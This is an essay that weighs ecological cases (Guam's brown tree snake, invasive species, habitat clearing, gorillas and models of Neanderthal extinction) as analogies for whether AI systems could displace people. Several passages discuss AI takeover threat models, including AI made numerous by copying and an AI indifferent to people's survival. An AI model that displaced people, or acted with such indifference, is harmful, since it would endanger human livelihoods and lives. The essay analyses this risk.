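In *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (2003), Wiles, Bart and Beck used surveys made between 1976 and 1998 to examine which birds lasted longest. Being able to nest and roost where snakes were uncommon helped most. The starling, for example, survived mainly in a built-up area, and the swiftlet in a cave. Species that laid many eggs also lasted longer. A large body delayed a species' disappearance but didn't prevent it.

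The loss of the birds also affected the trees, because birds had eaten their fruit and spread their seeds. Future Earth's *Invasive snake has impacts that cascade through forests on Guam* (2017) reports an estimate that the growth of new trees may have fallen by as much as 92 percent.

Whoever carried the snake to Guam did not know it would harm the birds, and a warning might have prevented that harm. But by the time Savidge published her explanation, the snake had been there for about forty years and few forest birds were left to save.

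### Predators, competitors and islands

*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues, 2020) cites a worldwide count of extinctions with known causes. The count lists invasive species as a cause of 261 of 782 animal extinctions (a third) and 39 of 153 plant extinctions (a quarter). No other cause appears more often, and hunting and farming both appear less often. The 2023 assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, found that invasive species had contributed to 60 percent of recorded extinctions but were the only cause of 16 percent.

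Both counts include only species that died out, so they can't show how often an introduction leads to an extinction. In both, extinctions often had several causes at once, as did the red squirrel's local losses, which came from competition, disease and the felling of woodland.

Invasive predators have contributed to the extinction of 142 bird, mammal and reptile species, and another 596 are at risk, according to Island Conservation (2025). Pyšek and colleagues conclude from observations of many groups, from earthworms to mammals, that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to drive a native species extinct.

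A plausible reason for the difference is that a native species may survive a competitor if it can use another food or kind of woodland, as red squirrels do among conifers. Eating different food does not protect a bird from an invasive predator.

In practice the two kinds of harm can be hard to tell apart. *Effects of the Invasive Common Myna (Acridotheres tristis) on Nest Site Competition* (Engel, Izhaki and Charter, 2025) compared the use of nest boxes in an Israeli village before and after the arrival of the common myna, an aggressive Asian bird. House sparrows, which need boxes with large entrances, occupied 68 percent fewer boxes after the myna arrived. Great tits, which could also use boxes with entrances too small for a myna, shifted towards those boxes, and more tits nested than before.

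Mynas seem to compete with other birds for nest sites, but they also eat their eggs and chicks. The researchers then let tits settle in boxes with small entrances, enlarged half of the entrances while the birds were sitting on eggs, and filmed 52 nests. Mynas were responsible for half of the attacks in which another animal ate eggs or chicks, and they also took over boxes to breed in. The size of the sparrows' decline is uncertain because the study covered only one village, for two breeding seasons before the mynas arrived and two after. The films are better evidence, because they show that what looks like competition can include predation on the young.

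According to IPBES, 90 percent of the extinctions caused mainly by invasive species happened on islands. Many island species live nowhere else, so they go extinct when the island's population dies out. They have nowhere to escape to, and many evolved without mammals that hunt or graze. New Zealand's native birds had no experience of predatory mammals, and Guam's had no defences against tree snakes.

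Rats have exploited this weakness for thousands of years. Austronesian seafarers took the Pacific rat with them as they settled remote islands, beginning around 3000 BC. *The impacts of biological invasions* (Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, 2025), a large recent review, says such introductions permanently changed the islands' ecology. People can reverse some of the damage. Pyšek and colleagues count the removal of rats and cats from increasingly large islands among the field's long-term successes. But removing the predators doesn't bring back extinct species that lived only on those islands.

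### Most introduced species displace nothing

The famous invaders are a small minority of introduced species. Pyšek and colleagues report that about 14,000 plant species have established themselves outside their native regions and about 2,500 of them have become invasive. Many other introduced plants never survive outside gardens and fields. Of 971 bird species that people released in new places between 1500 and 2000, 37 percent established themselves.

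Some introduced species are useful as well as harmful. Two species of rabbitfish have stripped algae from Mediterranean reefs but are also the most valuable catch in Cyprus, according to Haubrock and colleagues. Introduced honeybees pollinate crops but threaten native insects. Haubrock and colleagues add that judgements of harm are partly subjective, because people disagree about which changes matter.

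Plants offer the best evidence that newcomers and natives can live together. *Species invasions and extinction* (2008), by the ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines, reports that New Zealand had gained about 2,000 introduced plant species, roughly doubling its total, and had lost only three natives. It also reports many gains and few losses on other islands. If competition readily drove species extinct, New Zealand should have lost far more. But the count does not show that the natives are thriving, because it includes any species that survives, even if only on a single cliff.

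The fossil record also shows that few if any resident species died out through competition when land bridges or changes in climate allowed many species to move into new regions at once. One explanation is that no species can be good at everything. A plant that puts its energy into seeds has less for roots and leaves, so it spreads well but competes badly. If the same trade-offs apply to every species, a newcomer will outcompete the residents in some places and lose to them in others.

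### Extinctions that arrive late

A species can be doomed long before it disappears. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for the species that will die out because of past events. Recent invasions may have left a large extinction debt. According to Pyšek and colleagues, 37 percent of all recorded arrivals of alien species that became established date from 1970 to 2014, a period shorter than one generation of a long-lived tree.

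*Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* (Catford, Bode and Tilman, 2018) explains how introduced species could drive natives extinct even among plants. In its model, the landscape consists of many small sites, and each species can take sites from weaker competitors but not from stronger ones. The weaker competitors survive by spreading faster and reaching empty sites first.

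People can upset this balance by planting one species again and again. For two species, with people sowing only the better competitor, the model becomes:

dp₁/dt = (c₁p₁ + h) × (1 − p₁) − mp₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂ × (1 − p₁ − p₂) − (m + c₁p₁ + h) × p₂

- p₁ and p₂ are the shares of sites that the better and the worse competitor occupy.
- c₁ and c₂ are the rates at which each spreads to new sites.
- m is the death rate, here the same for both.
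- h is the extra supply of seed from people.

Suppose that m is 0.1 per year, c₁ is 0.2 and c₂ is 0.5. With no sowing, the better competitor settles at 50 percent of the sites and the worse one at 10 percent, and they coexist indefinitely. If people add a little seed, so that h is 0.02, the better competitor rises to 57 percent. The worse one can then no longer replace its losses, and it eventually dies out. But its decline slows to about 2 percent a year, a rate that takes about 32 years to halve its numbers. A botanist who returned after 50 years would still find it on a little over 1 percent of the sites, and might reasonably conclude that the two species coexist.

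Catford and colleagues simulated 20 species, with the tenth-best competitor as the invader. When they gave the invader extra seed, between three and seven of the ten weaker species eventually died out, depending on how much seed they added, while the nine better competitors were unaffected. Lowering the invader's death rate had a similar effect. A plant's death rate can fall when it leaves its natural enemies behind, as many plants do. On average, 473 European plants that now grow wild in the United States have 84 percent fewer kinds of fungi infecting them there than in Europe. In the simulations, raising the death rate of every species, as fires or mowing might, generally made the losses worse.

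The model gives good reason to think that competition can drive species extinct despite trade-offs, but less reason to think this is common. It assumes a strict ranking in which the better competitor always wins a site, and the extinctions it predicts are local. Catford and colleagues themselves say that most introduced plants don't receive a continual supply of seed from people. An extinction debt is also hard to test, because fifty years without an extinction would be expected with or without one. A better test is whether native populations keep shrinking after the newcomer has stopped spreading.

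### Arguments that rest on competition alone

The record of invasions partly supports the argument that AI systems could displace people through competition alone. Introduced competitors have often displaced native species, as happened to the red squirrel in most of England and Wales. Ecologists have much less evidence of competitors driving a species extinct. The record is therefore better evidence that people would lose territory or livelihoods than that they would die out.

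An argument for the worse outcome would need a further factor. In these cases it was a disease, a predator or the lack of any refuge, and in the model it was a supply of recruits from outside. AI systems have something like that outside supply, because people build and copy them, so they can become numerous without being able to maintain or reproduce themselves. Trade-offs also protect incumbents only from newcomers that are worse at something, and the evidence from squirrels does not show whether people would remain better than AI at anything.

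The answers to the five questions differ between the two invasions:

| | Red squirrels in Britain | Forest birds on Guam |
|---|---|---|
| By what route did the harm come? | Greys ate the same seeds and spread a lethal virus | Snakes ate the birds |
| Did the newcomer need the incumbent? | No | No, because lizards could replace birds as food |
| Could the incumbent move, or live another way? | Yes, in large conifer forests | Only where it could nest and roost away from snakes |
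| How fast was the change compared with adaptation? | About 7 years in the model with the virus, too few generations for much evolution | About four decades, too short for the birds to evolve defences |
| Who could have stopped it, and at what cost? | People, at almost no cost before the first releases. Rushton and colleagues estimated that saving Cumbria's reds would later require killing more than 60 percent of the greys | People, by keeping the snake off the island. Once it had spread, nobody identified the cause in time |

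## Farms and forests: species lost to human land use

Writers who compare AI with past displacements most often cite the animals that lost their land to people. In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, Rollo argues that a superintelligent AI would probably need materials and energy, and that its demand for them could marginalize people, as human demand has marginalized many other species.

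Clearing forest for farmland displaces animals through a different mechanism from the competition between red and grey squirrels. The farmer wants the ground, not the nuts and insects that the forest's animals eat. Competitors that eat different things can often coexist, but eating different food from the farmer doesn't help an animal whose trees are gone. In the competition equations, clearing lowers the carrying capacity for every forest species at once.

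### How clearing a forest removes a species

If farmers clear 90 percent of a forest that supports 1,000 monkeys, the monkeys that flee into the remaining tenth will find it already full, so the forest's monkey population will soon fall to about 100.

The remaining forest is rarely one block. Farmers tend to take the flat, fertile land and leave trees on slopes and along streams. Suppose they leave ten fragments with ten monkeys in each, and the monkeys will not cross open fields.

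Populations this small can die out through bad luck. If births and deaths are equally frequent, so that a population neither grows nor shrinks on average, the probability that it dies out within t years is

P = (bt / (1 + bt))^N

- N is the number of animals at the start.
- b is the yearly birth rate per animal, which here equals the death rate.

With a rate of 0.1, bt is 10 after a century. A single population of 100 monkeys then has less than one chance in 10,000 of dying out. That chance is 39 percent for a population of ten, so about four of the ten fragments will probably be empty. In an unbroken forest, monkeys from nearby would move into the empty areas, but here they can't, so an empty fragment stays empty.

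The formula is too optimistic, because it assumes a lucky group can grow without limit, although each fragment has room for only about ten monkeys. It also leaves out droughts, epidemics and inbreeding, which are especially dangerous to small groups. The last monkeys may therefore disappear generations after the clearing stopped, even if no one harms them directly.

### Estimating losses from area

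Larger areas contain more species. Ecologists describe the pattern with the species–area relation:

S = cA^z

- S is the number of species and A is the area.
- c is a constant that depends on the region and the kind of organism.
- z measures how steeply the number of species rises with area.

To predict extinctions, researchers run the relation backwards. The constant c cancels out, so the share of species that remains is the remaining share of the habitat raised to the power z. Most such predictions use a z of about 0.25. If 10 percent of a habitat is left, 0.1^0.25 gives 0.56, so about 56 percent of its species should survive in the long run. For a forest with 200 species of bird, the predictions are:

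| Forest lost | Species left in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 200 |
| 50% | 168 |
| 90% | 112 |
| 99% | 63 |

Clearing the first half of the forest eliminates 32 species. Raising the cleared share from 90 to 99 percent eliminates another 49, although it clears less than a fifth as much land. The result also depends on z. When 90 percent of the habitat is lost, 71 percent of species survive if z is 0.15, but only 45 percent survive if z is 0.35.

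Predictions of extinctions from habitat loss are almost always much higher than the number researchers observe. Many ecologists attributed the gap to extinction debt, meaning species that are doomed by habitat loss but haven't died out yet. He and Hubbell (2011), in *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss*, argued that most of this debt is a statistical mistake. The predictions are based on how much land must be surveyed to find the first individual of a species, but a species goes extinct only when the last individual is gone, which almost always requires the loss of more land.

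If a forest is divided into 100 squares and a species lives in four of them, scattered at random, someone searching the squares one by one will find it after about 20 on average, but someone clearing them will not eliminate it until about 81 are gone. Running the species-area curve backwards to estimate extinctions treats these two areas as the same. Stephen Hubbell told Scientific American, in *Hidden Assumption Inflates Species-Loss Predictions*, that the method assumes any loss of population, however small, dooms a species. Fangliang He and Hubbell tested the method on mapped forest plots and the ranges of American songbirds, and found that it could overestimate extinctions by more than 160 percent.

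Other ecologists disagreed, and Fattorini and Borges replied with *Species-area relationships underestimate extinction rates* (2012). Pereira and colleagues objected that the result depends on the layout of the clearing, while Thomas and Williamson objected that species die out for many reasons besides lost habitat. In a published reply, He and Hubbell agreed about the other causes of extinction but rejected the objection about layout. Another group later defended the original method, and He and Hubbell responded in *Estimating extinction from species-area relationships*.

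Estimates of species loss depend on when a species counts as lost. He and Hubbell count it when clearing reaches its last individual. By that standard, a monkey with ten survivors in one fragment is not counted as lost, although it has at least a 39 percent chance of dying out within a century. The 56 percent figure is therefore a rough guide to the distant future but a poor forecast of the next few decades. He and Hubbell warned against complacency and called habitat loss "a real and growing threat".

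### Which human activities do the most damage

In its 2019 global assessment, IPBES ranked the direct causes of recent biodiversity loss. Changes in land and sea use came first, followed by direct exploitation (mainly fishing, hunting and logging), climate change, pollution and invasive species.

Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, analysed the evidence gathered for that assessment. They selected 163 studies, from more than 45,000, that compared at least two of the five causes, so that a cause would not rank highly just because many people had studied it. Land and sea use again came first, though not significantly ahead of exploitation. Pollution rose to third. Climate change and invasive species mattered significantly less than the top two.

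Nearly 30 percent of the individual comparisons went against this order. In the oceans, exploitation came first and climate change second. Pollution may also be ranked too low, according to *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, a 2026 review, because the combined effect of many chemicals is hard to measure.

Invasive species rank low in Jaureguiberry and colleagues' comparison because it covers damage of every kind, mostly since 1970, including declines that may never end in extinction. They were the most frequent cause in the count of completed animal extinctions, many of which happened on islands. Invaders have wiped out many species with small ranges, and farming has reduced a much larger number without yet eliminating them.

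People have significantly altered about 75 percent of Earth's land, mainly for farms, cities and infrastructure, according to *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?* (2026). Yet *Circling the drain*, a paper on the extinction crisis, reports just under 700 recorded extinctions of vertebrate species in 520 years, around 1 percent of known vertebrates. The true number is certainly higher, because a species can go extinct before anyone describes it.

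### The weight of people, livestock and wild mammals

Biomass, the total weight of a group of living things, can show losses that a list of extinctions leaves out. People make up 36 percent of the world's mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59 percent, and wild mammals 5 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals. The figure for wild mammals is uncertain because researchers have global counts for only about 6 percent of land mammal species. But these include most of the heavy ones, and wild mammals' true share is very probably below 10 percent.

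In the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and domestic animals combined, according to Greenspoon and colleagues (2025) in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*. Wild mammals have since fallen to about 60 million tonnes, while people and domestic animals have reached about 1,100 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, where the team works.

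The percentages overstate the displacement. Even if wild mammals had kept all their 200 million tonnes, their share would have fallen from half to 15 percent, because people used fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops to feed far more mammals than the land had ever supported. The actual loss was still severe, at about 70 percent of their total weight.

Marine mammals lost about 70 percent of their biomass, largely to whaling and sealing rather than farming, although only about 2 percent of their species died out.

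### Gorillas: land, hunting and disease

Gorillas are the standard example in the AI debate because of Russell's gorilla problem. Their fate depends on people, but land loss explains less of their recent decline than the comparison suggests.

Close to 99 percent of all gorillas are western lowland gorillas, one of four subspecies, which live in the forests of western equatorial Africa. Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues (2018), in *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees*, combined surveys of 59 sites. At each site, field workers had walked through the forest and counted the nests that apes build to sleep in. The researchers estimated that 361,919 western lowland gorillas were alive in 2013, and that the number had been falling by 2.7 percent a year since 2005. At that rate there would be about 250,000 today, and the population would halve every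 25 years.

The best predictor of how many gorillas lived in a place was the presence of wildlife guards, followed by past outbreaks of Ebola, distance to a road and tree height. Gorillas became scarcer closer to roads where there were no guards, but slightly more common where there were. This is good evidence that roads harm gorillas mainly by letting hunters in, since guards can stop hunters but can't restore lost forest. It is not conclusive, because conservation bodies may post guards where gorillas are already numerous.

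In much of their range, hunting and disease have kept gorillas below the number that the remaining forest could support. *How Ebola Impacts Genetics of Western Lowland Gorilla Populations* (Le Gouar, Vallet and colleagues, 2009) reports that Ebola killed more than 90 percent of the gorillas in the populations it reached. Gabon lost half its gorillas between 1983 and 2000 (Maisels, Strindberg and colleagues, 2018), yet it still has more forest than any other country in their range. Gorillas do need that forest, and they are rare or absent where the trees are lower than 15 metres. Strindberg and colleagues expect oil palm plantations to become a growing threat.

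Hunting is the most widespread threat across 70 gorilla sites, ahead of logging, farming and mining, according to *The APES Atlas*, an article from the German gorilla charity Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe. The threats also combine, as in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where illegal miners moved into protected areas and ate thousands of Grauer's gorillas, according to the charity's *Gorillas on the IUCN Red List of Threatened Species*. That article gives an estimate of 3,800 survivors, but later surveys found more.

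| Subspecies | Number | Trend | Main threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland | About 362,000 in 2013 | Down 2.7 percent a year from 2005 to 2013 | Hunting, Ebola, damage to forest |
| Grauer's | Fewer than 7,000 | Down about 60 percent in 20 years | Mining, and the hunting that comes with it |
| Mountain | 1,063 at the last full count | Up from fewer than 620 in the 1980s | Human diseases, a very small range |

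The figures for Grauer's gorillas and the earlier figure for mountain gorillas come from *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), a summary by the German research institute Senckenberg of the first official assessment of how far the species has recovered. Hunting, logging and farming also harm the fourth subspecies, the Cross River gorilla.

People have harmed gorillas through hostility, indifference and ignorance. A hunter intends to kill the animal, even if he wants only its meat. A logging company knows that its road will let hunters in, and builds it anyway. A tourist with a cold may not know that gorillas can catch it. Infection and hunting for food have no obvious counterpart in AI systems, so a closer comparison would be a forest bird that lost its habitat when people cleared the trees for a plantation.

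### Species that gained, and species that people spared

Some wild animals have done well because of human land use, though nobody planned it. Scientific American reports that the white-tailed deer of North America now has the highest biomass of any wild land mammal. Wild boar benefited when people drove out the wolves that had hunted them.

People deliberately increased the numbers of animals they found useful, and cattle alone account for 38 percent of mammal biomass. The wild ancestor of cattle, the aurochs, died out in 1627, so the lineage survives only as the domesticated cattle that people found useful.

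Mountain gorillas survived because people worked hard to protect them. Almost every site where they live has patrols, legal protection, vets and every other kind of conservation work that the APES Atlas records. Visitors pay to see the gorillas, and neighbouring communities receive part of the money, which makes these communities less likely to see the animals as a threat. A Ugandan official told Xinhua that early results from a new census show the population has increased further (*Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts*, 2026).

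Affection, usefulness, law and low cost all contributed, but not equally. Law did little by itself. Killing a gorilla is illegal wherever gorillas live, yet 59 percent of western lowland gorillas have no guards to enforce the ban. Local custom can also protect gorillas, which are more common where people have a taboo against eating them. But most people followed such a taboo at only 5 percent of the sites studied.

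Mountain gorillas could be rescued because protecting them cost little. The two forests where they live cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, whereas western lowland gorillas range over almost 700,000. But the forests were no larger in the 1980s, when the population was at its lowest, so low cost was not enough to protect the gorillas. People also had to want them alive, or want the income they brought. Mountain gorillas make up only about 0.3 percent of all gorillas, so their recovery is weak evidence that people would pay to save the rest.

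Some other species recovered after people stopped killing them, where their habitat was still there. The IUCN, which keeps the international Red List of threatened species, moved the fin whale to a lower category of risk in the same update as the mountain gorilla, according to Discover Wildlife's *Mountain gorillas no longer Critically Endangered*. Greenspoon and colleagues also find a moderate rise in marine mammals in recent decades. Returning land to wildlife is harder because somebody is usually farming it, but it happens. Giant pandas increased after China protected and replanted forests, while eastern gorillas were declining, according to Discover Wildlife's *Giant panda population on the rise while eastern gorillas face extinction*.

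These gains can be temporary. Senckenberg warns that mountain gorillas could quickly lose theirs if protection stopped, so they still depend on people's goodwill. An AI system indifferent to people would lack the goodwill that saved the gorillas, even if it would give up little by sparing them.

### Answers to the five questions

1. *By what route did the harm come?* People turned habitat into farmland, which lowered its carrying capacity for wild species and left many of them in small, isolated populations. Gorillas lost more in recent decades to hunting and disease.

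2. *Did the newcomer need the incumbent?* People needed a few species, such as cattle, and greatly increased their numbers. They could do without most of the others, or thought they could.

3. *Could the incumbent move, or live another way?* Deer and boar could live among farms. Animals that needed unbroken forest could not.

4. *How fast was the change compared with adaptation?* Farmers can clear a forest within one generation of gorillas, which breed slowly. The resulting extinctions may take centuries.

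5. *Who could have stopped it, and at what cost?* Only people could. Protecting mountain gorillas took patrols, vets and two small forests, but protecting every forest species would have meant giving up a great deal of farmland.

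## The Neanderthals: replacement by a close relative

The Neanderthals were a species of human who lived in Europe and western Asia for almost 400,000 years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) settled in Europe. Unlike farmers and gorillas, Neanderthals and modern humans lived in much the same way. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined data from archaeological sites with simulations of the ice-age climate and found that the two species had similar niches, so one could have excluded the other, as Gause saw in his tubes.

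Researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared. Researchers have reproduced the disappearance in models where modern humans had an advantage, in models where the two species were equal, and even in a model without modern humans.

### Dates and DNA

Modern humans reached the eastern Mediterranean more than 100,000 years ago, but those early lineages died out, and the lasting settlement of Europe came much later. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the overlap between Neanderthals and modern humans in that region to about 47,000 years ago. Across Europe, Neanderthal remains and tools mostly end around 40,000 years ago, according to *Buca della Iena and Grotta del Capriolo* (2025), a study of two Italian sites.

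Neanderthals and modern humans shared Europe for roughly 7,000 years, but they may have overlapped only briefly in any one place. *The Human Remains From the MIS 6 Site of Grotta Del Poggio* (2025) describes a short overlap in Italy, with little or no contact, after modern humans arrived there 44,000 to 43,000 years ago. In Belgium, the dates of bone tools suggest that the two species did not overlap at all.

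Southern Spain may be an exception. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* (2020) argues that Neanderthals survived there until about 36,000 years ago. Such late dates are doubtful because contamination with modern carbon makes old bones look younger.

The two species interbred, and people of non-African descent carry about 1 to 4 percent Neanderthal DNA. According to *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025), most of it probably entered the modern human population in a single period, which two recent estimates place at 50,500–43,500 and 49,000–45,000 years ago. But Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied 27 late Neanderthals from Belgium and France and found no sign that they had recent modern human ancestors.

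### Competition aided by culture

*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) modifies the competition equations so that each species' carrying capacity depends on its culture, meaning its tools and skills. A population with better skills can feed more people, and a larger population invents and preserves more skills. A population can therefore settle at either of two levels, small with few skills or large with many.

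*Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) models competition between the two species when they are equally intelligent and otherwise identical. Suppose an area can support 40 people without a certain skill and 100 with it, and the competition coefficient is 0.5 in both directions. If neither species has the skill, both settle at about 27 and coexist. If 100 modern humans have it and the Neanderthals do not, the room left for Neanderthals is 40 − 0.5 × 100, or −10, so they die out. If the Neanderthals had acquired the skill and grown to 100 first, the modern humans would have died out instead.

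Gilpin and colleagues found that a small group of modern humans with a more developed culture could displace a larger Neanderthal population. Displacement was more likely when populations grew faster than cultures changed, presumably because the group could then grow large enough to keep its skills before losing them.

The model assumes the cultural difference, but archaeologists disagree about whether that difference was large enough to matter. Wakano and colleagues also left out interbreeding and any learning between the species, so the Neanderthals in the model could not copy a useful tool from modern humans. A competition coefficient also does not distinguish between eating a rival's food and killing the rival. Marcus Feldman told Stanford University that there was presumably "a lot of violence going on at that time" (*Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say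 Stanford researchers*, 2016), but researchers have no direct evidence of such fighting.

### Climate against competition

Europe's climate swung abruptly between cold and mild while the Neanderthals were disappearing. The climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated Neanderthals and modern humans spreading across Eurasia as temperature, rainfall and vegetation changed (*Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, 2020). In the simulation, the two species competed for the same food and occasionally interbred, and he could switch off each process to see whether the Neanderthals still died out. The extinction looked realistic only when he made modern humans considerably better at exploiting scarce food. Abrupt climate change mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but was not a major cause of the extinction overall.

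Because Timmermann set the advantage himself, the simulation shows that competition would have required one but doesn't show that modern humans had it. It also doesn't identify the advantage, though his institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, suggests better hunting, more resistance to disease or higher fertility.

Other evidence counts against climate as the only cause. Neanderthals had survived more dramatic climate changes before. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) reports that the territory suitable for them did not shrink as their numbers fell. In 15,520 new simulations, climate change rarely drove them extinct unless the modern human population grew large, according to Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026).

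### Repeated migration and chance

Feldman also helped build a model in which modern humans have no advantage, described in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017). The model starts with bands of Neanderthals in Europe and bands of modern humans in Africa. At each step, one randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another random band from the same region replaces it. Occasionally a band from Africa gets the chance to fill a vacancy in Europe. Even so, modern humans always end up occupying all of Europe.

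Even with no advantage, modern humans would probably replace the Neanderthals eventually, because more would arrive from Africa if those in Europe died out. The Neanderthals could not return once they died out. Suppose Europe has room for 100 bands. With no advantage, the descendants of a newly settled band have a 1 in 100 chance of eventually taking over. The chance that at least one of 100 such bands eventually succeeds is about 63 percent, and with 300 bands it is about 95 percent.

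Kolodny and Feldman also let Neanderthals migrate into Africa in their model, at the same rate per band. The species from the larger region still usually replaced the other. The odds in its favour were roughly the square of the ratio of the two populations, so if Africa had three times as many bands as Europe, the odds in favour of modern humans were about nine to one.

Kolodny and Feldman offer the model as a null hypothesis, an explanation to rule out before concluding that modern humans had an advantage. They do not claim that the two species were equal. They add that the burst of new tools and art in Europe around this time may have been a result of the expansion rather than its cause.

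### Small populations

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, left modern humans out of their simulations. They used software that conservation biologists use to estimate an endangered species' risk of extinction, and gave their Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers. They simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years, running each setting ten times. These populations faced inbreeding, random fluctuations in births and deaths, and Allee effects, which are the difficulties of finding mates and helpers when few people are around.

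Inbreeding alone threatened only populations of 50. Allee effects were much more dangerous. In the model, the share of women who give birth in a year is

E = p₀ × N / (N + A)

- N is the size of the population.
- p₀ is the share who would give birth if people were plentiful, here 33 percent, or one birth every three years.
- A is the strength of the Allee effect, equal to the population size at which births fall to half their normal rate.

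A population of 1,000 died out in all ten runs when A was 301. At that value, the share giving birth each year was about 25 percent (33 × 1,000 / 1,301), which means one birth every four years instead of every three. Some recent hunter-gatherers have even longer gaps between births. *Living on the edge* (2019) reported a similar sensitivity in another population model, where a fall of less than 1.5 percent in the survival of the youngest children led to extinction within 2,000 years.

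Small numbers alone do not explain when the Neanderthals died out. According to Vaesen and colleagues, the Neanderthal population was already small about 400,000 years ago, yet it lasted until modern humans came. They suggest that modern humans may have contributed to the extinction by settling between Neanderthal groups and isolating them. Cleared fields isolate monkeys in forest fragments in the same way.

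New genetic evidence further weakens the case for inbreeding as a cause of extinction. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no signs of mating between close relatives in the Neanderthals they studied, and no buildup of harmful mutations. Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, said that this population "does not seem to be dying out" (Day, *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, 2026). Other groups may have been less healthy. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* (2019) interprets abnormal bones from one Spanish cave as signs of inbreeding.

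The species as a whole also had little genetic diversity. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) found that most late Neanderthals in Europe descended from a maternal lineage that began to diversify in southwestern France about 65,000 years ago. These Neanderthals had therefore recovered from one severe contraction before modern humans arrived.

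### Why the outcome does not reveal the cause

The Neanderthals can disappear in all of these models, so their disappearance alone does not show that modern humans were superior, let alone more intelligent. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need evidence on points where the models' predictions differ, such as how long the replacement took and what happened during it.

*Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (Shultz, Montrey and Shultz, 2018) tested whether modern humans replaced Neanderthals by chance or because they had an advantage. In its model, 50 Neanderthal bands and 50 modern human bands stood in a line. When a band at the border died out, the neighbours on either side competed for its place. If each side had an equal chance, either species could win, and replacement took five times as long as when modern humans had a 55 percent chance. For replacement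 to finish within 10,000 years, bands in the equal contest could last only about four years on average, which is too short to raise children. With the 55 percent chance, they could last about 20 years.

Replacement by chance takes much longer when there are more bands. Kolodny and Feldman also modelled bands arranged in a chain. With 100 bands in a chain ten steps long, each territory typically changed hands 28 times during the replacement, or about once in 430 years if the overlap lasted 12,000 years. With 500 bands in a chain of 50 steps, it changed hands 694 times, or once in 17 years. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation only if there were few bands, and an overlap of 7,000 years makes it even less plausible.

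Shultz and colleagues also argue that if chance had moved the border back and forth, Neanderthals should sometimes have advanced far into Africa, but nobody has found their remains there. Kolodny and Feldman avoid this problem by assuming that migration went only one way. Shultz and colleagues reply, reasonably, that a species probably already has an advantage if it can spread into its rival's territory and the rival cannot do the same.

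Modern humans' advantage over the Neanderthals could have been very small. In one model, a 52 percent chance of filling each vacancy made replacement almost certain. The advantage need not have involved intelligence, since slightly shorter gaps between births would have been enough. The evidence as a whole favours some advantage over a Neanderthal population that was already small, but nobody knows what it was.

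### Absorption by interbreeding

Neanderthals could also have disappeared by having children with modern humans. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) models small groups of modern humans repeatedly joining Neanderthal communities. In the model, modern human genes almost completely replaced Neanderthal ones within 10,000 to 30,000 years, even though neither species had an advantage.

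In a simpler model of this dilution, newcomers make up 0.5 percent of the parents in every generation, so the Neanderthal share of the ancestry after t generations is 0.995^t. It falls to 5 percent after about 600 generations, or 15,000 years.

If the Neanderthals had been absorbed through interbreeding within their own groups, the last of them should have had a good deal of modern human ancestry, but the Belgian and French ones did not. Absorption may instead have happened within modern human groups, and Arizona State University's *Archeologists investigate Ice Age hominins' adaptability to climate change* describes modelling of this. But Wakano and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which even a little interbreeding along an advancing front left modern humans with far more Neanderthal DNA than people have today. Some absorption did happen, since people today have Neanderthal DNA, but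 it was probably not the main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance.

Whether absorption counts as displacement depends on whether losses to the group or to its members matter. A fully absorbed population no longer exists as a separate group, but its members may have kept their land and raised as many children as before. For someone worried about harm to individuals, this is much milder than starvation. Estimates of how often newcomers displace incumbents should therefore count absorption separately.

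### How writers on AI use the case

Some writers on AI think the Neanderthals are the closest parallel to humanity's position, because AI systems might compete with people for resources more directly than people compete with elephants. They also use the case to answer the hopeful argument that AI systems would suffer losses from violence, could gain more by trading, and would be divided among themselves. Modern humans probably also suffered losses from violence and fought one another, yet the Neanderthals disappeared.

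Others reply that one case shows that replacement can happen, but not that it usually does, and that the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent is weak. Some doubt that modern humans caused the extinction and attribute it mainly to climate. The simulations make the climate explanation hard to defend, but the objection about intelligence is sound. The case is therefore better evidence for the danger of competitors with similar needs than for the danger of superior intelligence.

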